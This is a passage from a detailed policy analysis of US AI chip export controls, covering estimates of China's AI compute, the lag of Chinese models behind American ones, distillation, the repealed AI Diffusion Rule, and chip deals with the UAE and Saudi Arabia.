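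Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. They concluded that the site runs about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That would make it one of the largest AI data centers in China, but with only 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

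Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computers' current power use at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 kilowatts for a server full of H200s. China has enough electricity to supply the extra power, but Huawei's customers have to pay for it.

The comparison with Colossus 2 is better evidence of how concentrated China's chips are than of its national total, since China may spread its chips over more sites. The chip count is also indirect because satellites cannot see what is in the racks. Epoch used its own sales estimates to assume their contents, so the Horinger count cannot fully confirm those estimates.

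### Market share is not output

Chinese chipmakers supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, about 1.65 million out of 4 million. Huawei accounted for 812,000 of them and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, for 256,000. Nvidia still led with 55 percent, down from the 95 percent it says it had before the controls. These figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Chinese firms have probably taken the lead in 2026 because Nvidia has sold so few H200s in China. Nvidia could regain some market share if the RTX Pro cards that Chinese companies ordered arrive.

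Market share can rise without anyone in China making another chip. If Nvidia had sold nothing there in 2025, the Chinese share would have been

1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 0.16) ≈ 91 percent,

where the 0.16 million are AMD's chips. Chinese companies would have had far less computing power.

Both critics and supporters of the controls can therefore cite the 41 percent figure. Critics argue that Nvidia is losing a market it once dominated to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Supporters respond that these chipmakers still could not supply half of their home market, even with government backing and restrictions on Nvidia. The critics are right that Nvidia has lost business, but the supporters have the better evidence on the amount of compute, which matters more for China's ability to train frontier models.

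### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Many critics argue that the controls have pushed China into building an industry it would otherwise have neglected. ASML likewise predicts that a blockade under the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML could still be right, though it has an obvious interest because China provides about a fifth of its sales.

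China was already trying hard to make its own chips before the US export controls of October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and a larger one in 2019, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 called for much greater self-sufficiency in chips. Huawei introduced its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, and SMIC was shipping 7-nanometer chips by 2021. But some of this was a response to American pressure, because the US had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

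The effort has grown since 2022. Beijing started a third fund in 2024, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Chinese AI companies that had preferred Nvidia began buying Ascends, and CXMT moved into HBM. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding stacked dies, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The timing fits the critics' argument, but the worldwide AI boom would have increased demand for Chinese chips even without the controls.

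To show that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, one would have to estimate what China would have done without them. Controls on finished chips send customers to Huawei, but controls on chipmaking machines, memory and access to foreign factories limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. The first effect is probably real, though Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it would protect Huawei even if Washington allowed unrestricted chip sales.

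The evidence for the second effect is better. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in two years, when Huawei could still get around the rules. SMIC reached 7 nanometers in 2021, and five years later Epoch AI still puts SMIC's best mass-production process in that class. TSMC went from 7 to 5 nanometers in two years with the help of EUV machines.

Without the controls, Huawei would probably be making more and better chips today, but in Taiwan and with Korean memory. China would have more compute but be less self-sufficient. Critics can therefore be right that the controls have made China more self-sufficient, even though the controls have also reduced the number of chips it can make. How much this self-sufficiency matters depends largely on when China can build its own EUV machines, because until then SMIC can expand its factories but will struggle to make much denser chips.

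## How much compute China has and how far its models trail

The most complete public estimate is that Chinese companies had access to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, about a seventh of the world's AI compute. Their best models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both figures are rough, and whether they are consistent with each other depends on if one compares countries or individual developers.

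### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk, which made the estimate, added up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

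The range for the total runs from the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends. China's total would be near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so a properly calculated 90 percent range would probably be narrower, assuming the four individual ranges are sound.

Legal imports are the best documented because the sellers are public companies. Most of these chips are H20s. The 1.5 million or so H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures arithmetic speed. By memory bandwidth, they would equal about 1.8 million H100s, so China is better equipped to run models than the total suggests.

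Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents, and Alibaba and several smaller chipmakers for the rest, all at advertised speeds.

The figure for rented chips is the least reliable. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known project, including a large ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, and then added an allowance for unreported deals. The three deals with INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance come to about 120,000 H100s, so most of the million is an educated guess. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. This is probably too pessimistic, because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the data center. The more serious limit is that the rented chips are scattered over many sites.

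Two checks give some support to the total. In a companion article, Nick Corvino worked backward from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving, and also got about 2.8 million. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official figures usually are, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total for ChinaTalk's three sources inside China. The official figure may cover different chips, though, so the match could be partly luck.

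Analysts can easily count the same chip twice. If Megaspeed bought a server for Malaysia, one analyst may list it as smuggled and another as rented. Epoch AI avoids this by counting a chip as smuggled only if it physically entered China. If ByteDance rents a chip from Oracle, the chip counts toward both China's 2.8 million and Oracle's holdings, so the Chinese and US shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

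### China's share of the world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much smaller share because it counts only what Chinese companies own. It estimates that these companies held just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Google alone had about 25 percent. China's share had been falling.

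The 5 percent estimate leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8 percent of a world total of 20 million. The two estimates therefore roughly agree on the chips they both cover. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips raises the share to about 9 percent.

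In October 2026, Epoch AI published a database of chip imports, which it updated in November. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The database counts chips by location rather than owner, and it may include some smuggled chips that Chinese customs recorded, so the difference between the two estimates does not mean that China's share doubled.

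China's share probably fell during 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at the same rate, the world had about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The chips already in China, plus a year of domestic production at 1.1 million and the few H200s that Nvidia sold there, would come to about 3 million, or 6 percent of the total. Smuggling in 2026 would raise this share somewhat, but China would need another 2 million H100-equivalents to return to 10 percent.

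### How far the models trail

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models took an average of seven months to reach the same level, ranging from four to 14. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 152. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150), which was eight months old at the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153), which was five months old.

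The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the questions were not public. On those tests, V4 was closer to GPT-5.

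CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched a model released four months before GLM-5.2.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, drew attention in July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the leading American models at designing web pages on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag by the age of American models with similar scores. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and, based on preliminary results, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

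K3 did worse in government tests of hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. On average, K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

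Some measures showed the gap almost closing. Stanford University's *AI Index* put it at 2.7 percent on a user-preference leaderboard in March. Bloomberg's research arm found that Chinese models scored 6 percent lower than US models in June, down from a gap of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

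Then new American models came out, and by December 8 American companies held all top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap had been four points in January. It grew partly because a new version of the index gives more weight to private questions and complex tasks. But six of the 14 extra points appeared in little more than a month, while the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one.

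| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Arena user votes, from Stanford | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| US government tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| US government tests, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
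| Artificial Analysis index, MiniMax-M4 | December 2026 | 18 points |

### Why the measures disagree

The same gap in scores means a shorter lag in months when the leading models are improving faster. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points. Eight points is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

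A percentage difference on Arena has little meaning by itself, because the ratings have no natural zero. If the top model has a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points. The rating formula turns this into the share of votes the better model should win:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56 percent.

Users would still prefer the Chinese model's answer 44 percent of the time. Their votes are a reasonable guide to which chatbot people will like, but many of their requests are too easy to reveal a difference between two good models, and voters may reward style. CAISI rates models on a similar scale by whether they solve hard tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

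Easy benchmarks also hide differences between models. In three high-school mathematics competitions, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored between 95 and 100 percent. In CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. Averaging many tests on which both models score near the maximum would make them look much closer than they are.

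### From months to compute

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. A lag of seven months is then equivalent to a difference of

15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9.

In other words, the best Chinese model is about as good as one the leaders could train today with a fifth of their effective compute. If efficiency is really growing tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold and the same lag represents a larger difference:

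| Lag | At 15-fold growth | At 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 7 months | 4.9 times | 9.8 times |
| 14 months | 24 times | 96 times |

The import database implies that the United States has about seven times as much total compute as China, which is within the range expected for a seven-month lag between their models.

But individual companies train the models, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, about as much as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Grok 4, released five months earlier, took 119 times as many, yet the two models score 146 and 147. If both companies had used equally good methods and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, DeepSeek's 119-fold disadvantage should have put it about 21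 months behind.

Comparing DeepSeek with Grok 4 makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because Grok 4 took an unusual amount of compute for its score. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 16 times as many operations as DeepSeek's V3.2, which would imply a lag of about 12 months. But V3.2 roughly matched OpenAI's o3, released seven and a half months earlier, so even this comparison doesn't explain why the lag was that short.

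### Efficient engineering

Chinese developers use compute efficiently. Like DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Cunningham estimates that pretraining it took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a twentieth of what Grok 4 took. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so he assumed the same amount as for a Meituan model.

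This can explain a short lag only if American companies are less efficient, but OpenAI uses the same kind of design in its open-weight models. The evidence from prices is mixed. In the spring, DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests. By December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 15 points higher.

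### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by distillation, which lets it benefit from expensive training that another company paid for. The developer sends many questions to a better model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the better model to grade the attempts of the developer's model during reinforcement learning.

Distillation would produce roughly the pattern that Epoch AI finds. A company can't copy a model until it gets access, and copying alone won't put it ahead, so it would stay a few months behind however good it became at copying. But a company that adopted the leaders' published methods instead would show the same pattern.

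The Decoder reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and says K3's poor results in hacking support the accusation. This makes some sense because American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a copier would get few good examples to learn from. But GLM-5.2 is a counterexample, because its lag was shorter in cybersecurity than overall. Moonshot may just have spent less effort on K3's hacking ability.

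Anthropic has also said several times that it traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies. scaling01 notes that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, which could be a sign of large-scale distillation. He gives this little weight because catching up is easier than leading and he looked only at the fastest-improving Chinese companies. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but outsiders cannot say by how many months.

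### Concentrated, hidden and unreleased resources

China seems to be spreading its chips across many developers, although a country with few chips could keep up by giving most of them to one or two. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

China may not need to concentrate its chips for training runs of the current size. About 7,800 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform the computation Cunningham estimates for K3 in three months. That is 0.3 percent of ChinaTalk's total, so a national shortage of chips does not prevent a run like K3's. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 160,000 H100s, or 6 percent of the total, preferably in one place. Huawei's Horinger data center, one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of only about 81,000 H100s.

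Hidden compute could account for part of the discrepancy. If China had 4.8 million H100-equivalents, the top of ChinaTalk's range, the rest of the world would have about three times as much compute as China instead of six times. Hidden compute is a less convincing explanation for individual models, because Epoch AI estimates training compute mainly from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. A secret cluster would not change either number, though it could have supported more experiments and reinforcement learning.

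Unreleased American models make China's real lag longer than the published one. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company announced it on April 7 but gave it only to selected organizations. The public got a similar model, Fable 5, in June, so dating that level of ability from the public release would put it three and a half months late. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but they seem to hold them back for less time. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States may account for about a month of the difference.

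He also points out that the usual lag measures how long ago the leaders had what the follower has now, not how long the follower will need to reach today's best model. From the trends in July, he projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in late December, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in 2026 that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." The quote comes from meeting minutes that Zhang (2026) describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, differences in talent, models and applications stem from computing power, and DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute.

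According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, around ten times as many as the best Chinese models use. DeepSeek had just raised $7.4 billion, but it could not afford to train such a large model even if it spent all of that money on compute.

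DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), said it had not verified the related transcript circulating online. DeepSeek paused a further fundraising round, partly because the leak had frustrated Liang, which suggests that at least some of the leaked material is genuine. But Liang was trying to raise money, so he had a reason to say he lacked money and chips.

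Liang also blamed factors other than chips, and his answers suggest that compute does not explain all the differences. In an unofficial translation by The Low Down (2026), he said the gap in the later stages of training was mainly in high-quality human-labeled data. DeepSeek could expand labeling only so fast, he said, and the limit was not "set by money or cards", meaning AI chips. About half of its core researchers were labeling data, and he expected Chinese companies to solve the problem within a year. He also complained that China had far too many companies building basic models, which spread its resources thin.

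The shortage also affects how DeepSeek serves its users. According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these chips could realistically process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion with mostly the smaller V4 Flash. He estimates demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot. DeepSeek can therefore meet its demand with Huawei chips if most customers accept the smaller model, but probably not if they all want the better one. Flash already handles an estimated 70 percent of DeepSeek's traffic from AI agents.

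Publishing a model's weights eases this problem because other companies can then run the model on their own chips, but it also brings in less money. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to spend on compute even where they can buy it.

Chinese developers can also use Huawei chips for training, but slowly. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pretrain a model like K3, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in five. The final run may use only a fifth of the compute needed to develop a model, so the total delay could be longer. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to use Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

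### Whether the controls caused the gap

The controls have almost certainly limited how many good chips Chinese companies have. Buyers pay a large markup for smuggled chips, which they would have no reason to do if they could order all they wanted from Nvidia. More compute helps developers build better models, so the controls have probably made Chinese models somewhat worse than they would have been, though it is much harder to say by how much.

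We can't observe how far China's models would trail without the controls. Epoch's measurements of the lag start in 2023, after the first rule, so they don't show whether the lag grew when the rule took effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after that rule, and American investment in AI then rose sharply. American companies had more money, so they would have pulled ahead in compute to some degree even if Chinese companies could have bought the same chips. Since January 2026, the Chinese government has also been keeping out H200 chips that the US government had licensed.

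The effects of the controls also came late. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and in 2026 Huawei was still using dies from Taiwan and foreign memory it had stockpiled. The small lag in 2025 and the wider gap in December 2026 are therefore both weak evidence about whether strict controls work. The controls may even have shortened the lag in one respect, by giving Chinese developers a stronger reason to save compute and distill American models.

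A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. Suppose Chinese developers would have had twice as much compute without the controls, and that their results depended only on effective compute. With 15-fold growth a year, the controls would have added

12 × log 2 ÷ log 15 ≈ 3.1 months

to the lag. If they would have had three times as much, the answer is 4.9 months. With 50-fold growth, the two figures fall to 2.1 and 3.4 months. Nobody knows which multiple is right, and the formula ignores the compute that developers need for experiments and users.

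The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide a better test because it could remove a large part of China's compute at once, but its effect on the lag would still be hard to detect. Rented chips make up a little over a third of ChinaTalk's total. By the same formula, losing all of them would add about two months to the lag, assuming 15-fold growth. New model releases have already moved the lag between four and 14 months since 2023.

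## How the controls affect other countries

About 18 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up outside the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's import database. That is more than China has, yet other countries train almost no frontier models. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated training compute of the models in another Epoch database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026. The total leaves out models with no compute estimate, but a frontier-scale run in a third country would probably have attracted attention.

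### Location, ownership and control

One reason for the difference is that American companies own many of the chips in other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership also does not reliably show who uses the chips, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI, for example, rents most of its compute from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

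*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the whole AI supply chain. The report links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four for activity on its territory. According to the report, neither kind of connection proves that a government has control.

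The Irish government can tax and regulate a Microsoft data center near Dublin, and could cut off its electricity, but it has no practical way to make Microsoft train a model for Ireland. The US government can restrict which foreign customers Microsoft serves there. A government has the most control over chips when they are on its territory and run by a company it owns or directs. Few countries outside the United States and China have such a company with enough chips to train a frontier model.

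### Who else could train a frontier model

A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 H100s for three months. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $4.8 billion, and they would draw about 200 megawatts before cooling. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a run among the largest at the end of 2026 would need about ten times as much compute as Grok 4's.

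France has enough electricity to train frontier AI. Its net exports in 2024 averaged about 10 gigawatts, 50 times what the Grok 4 cluster would draw. It also has good researchers and Europe's best-known AI developer, Mistral AI, and BIS does not require French companies to get a license for advanced chips. But Mistral raised only €1.7 billion in its September 2025 funding round, less than half the price of the chips in the Grok 4 cluster. Britain has plenty of talent, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns DeepMind and most of the chips it uses.

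South Korea may be closer to being able to train a frontier model. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and four large Korean companies. If the chips are all Blackwells, they have about as much computing power as 650,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in less than a month. But they will be split among five owners, and delivery will take years.

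For these countries, money and the lack of a large AI company matter more than export policy. Export policy has its largest effect in the Persian Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and the energy but have needed American licenses for the chips since 2023.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarizes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. BIS also wanted the largest clusters built where the risk of diversion or misuse was low.

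The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners | No license for companies based in these countries | No license if stored securely |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then refusal | Presumption of denial for local companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

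The cap for each country in the middle tier was a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

With that many chips, a training run like Grok 4's would take more than nine months, which is about the longest that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense. A government could double its cap by giving the United States security assurances. Small buyers could also each get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

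Large data center operators could avoid most individual licenses by becoming "validated end users". Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes two kinds. A universal operator, from the United States or a favored ally, could build in most of the world under one authorization, but could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A national operator, from a middle-tier country, needed approval for each country and had its own quantity limit, which the White House put at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

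The percentages allowed American companies to build far more in a country than its national cap. Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 5 million H100-equivalents, so it could have put 350,000 of them in the UAE. In practice, the rule limited other countries' own companies more tightly than it limited data centers on their territory.

The control on weights covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, which would have included Grok 4. The reason for it was that someone who obtains a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. It also applied to some models trained abroad on American chips, so a company could not avoid it just by training in another country.

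### Objections and repeal

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the favored countries. Poland and Portugal were subject to the cap and Germany and Spain were not, even though goods normally move freely among all four. The European Commission complained that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Chip companies also warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound, which cites The Register.

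When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS also objected to the paperwork and the damage to diplomatic relations.

This did not repeal the rule, despite the headlines. The Commerce Department told GAO, Congress's audit agency, that it had only begun the repeal process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO accepted this but concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent the instruction.

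On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the promised replacement to the White House for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS withdrew the draft two weeks later. BIS formally repealed the original rule in its November rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed the control on weights and most of the other provisions, but kept an exception for chips sent abroad for development, manufacturing and storage. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so an AI chip shipped from Taiwan to almost any destination is still under US jurisdiction.

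### Agreements and export promotion

The administration has negotiated with individual governments instead of applying a worldwide formula, and it has encouraged companies to sell chips. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler called this a "bold, inclusive strategy" for trusted countries. Jenner & Block predicted in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that chip restrictions could also give Washington leverage in trade talks and other negotiations.

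President Trump began the promotion side of the policy in July 2025 with an executive order that set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for a foreign market. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can get diplomatic support and help from federal lenders. A buyer that takes the whole package would find it harder to switch to a Chinese supplier than one that buys only chips. A selected package can still need an export license.

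### The United Arab Emirates

Trump and the UAE's president announced an AI partnership in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

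The first large approval for G42 was much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, provided the company met security and reporting requirements. That is about 88,000 H100-equivalents, which is 75 percent more than the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for the whole country. G42 could use them to repeat Grok 4's training run in five and a half months, but a run ten times as large would take about four and a half years.

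BIS then removed the quantity limits for selected buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the terms that took effect on July 10:

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No license |
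| MGX, a state-backed investment company | License applications reviewed favorably |
| Other companies | License or individual approval |

G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. The rule does not define the phrase, so G42 might meet the condition by moving its legal headquarters, which would not by itself change who directs the company.

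BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's export controls, its investments in the United States and its help against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the chips more directly as a reward for that help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also mentions the revenue for American companies.

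Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its security risks. Part of the controversy concerns MGX, which had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story. This is a reason to ask how the administration made the decision, but it does not show that the investment influenced the rule.

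American companies are also meant to use much of the UAE's new compute. G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, it could power 500,000 Blackwells, enough to complete a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about four months. Although the UAE would host enough compute to train a frontier model, OpenAI would decide what to train with it.

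### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, received the same 35,000-chip authorization as G42 in November 2025. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licenses.

The Saudi state controls Humain. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) names the kingdom's Public Investment Fund as the company's owner. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has since taken a 49 percent stake for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

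Even so, Humain will not use all of its chips for Saudi projects. Of the 84 megawatts in the October plan, 50 are for an unnamed American customer. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain is also running AMD's MI355X for customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". That chip is well above the limits for case-by-case review of sales to China. According to Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026), Amazon planned to open its own cloud data centers in Saudi Arabia in 2026.

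### Whether wide sales create dependence or spread capability

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that Gulf countries will buy AI systems from someone, and that American chips will keep them close to the United States. There is some evidence for this, since G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Buyers of Nvidia chips also come to depend on Nvidia's software and on permission to buy the next generation.

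The threat that these countries would otherwise turn to Huawei was weaker. Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's by computing power, and Chinese developers want all of it. Huawei could perhaps equip a few showcase projects abroad, but not multi-gigawatt data center campuses. That could change around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario.

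Critics worry that the chips will help China. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports the fear that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. According to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Core42's chief executive called some of the commentary on the deal "inaccurate", and the company says the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security.

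The critics' objection was reasonable in July, when BIS did not treat ordinary rentals as exports, but the November rule weakens it. The rule adds a limit on rentals to the controls on prohibited uses and users, which the July exemption does not override. G42 therefore needs a license if it knows that chips it is importing will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 H100s provide.

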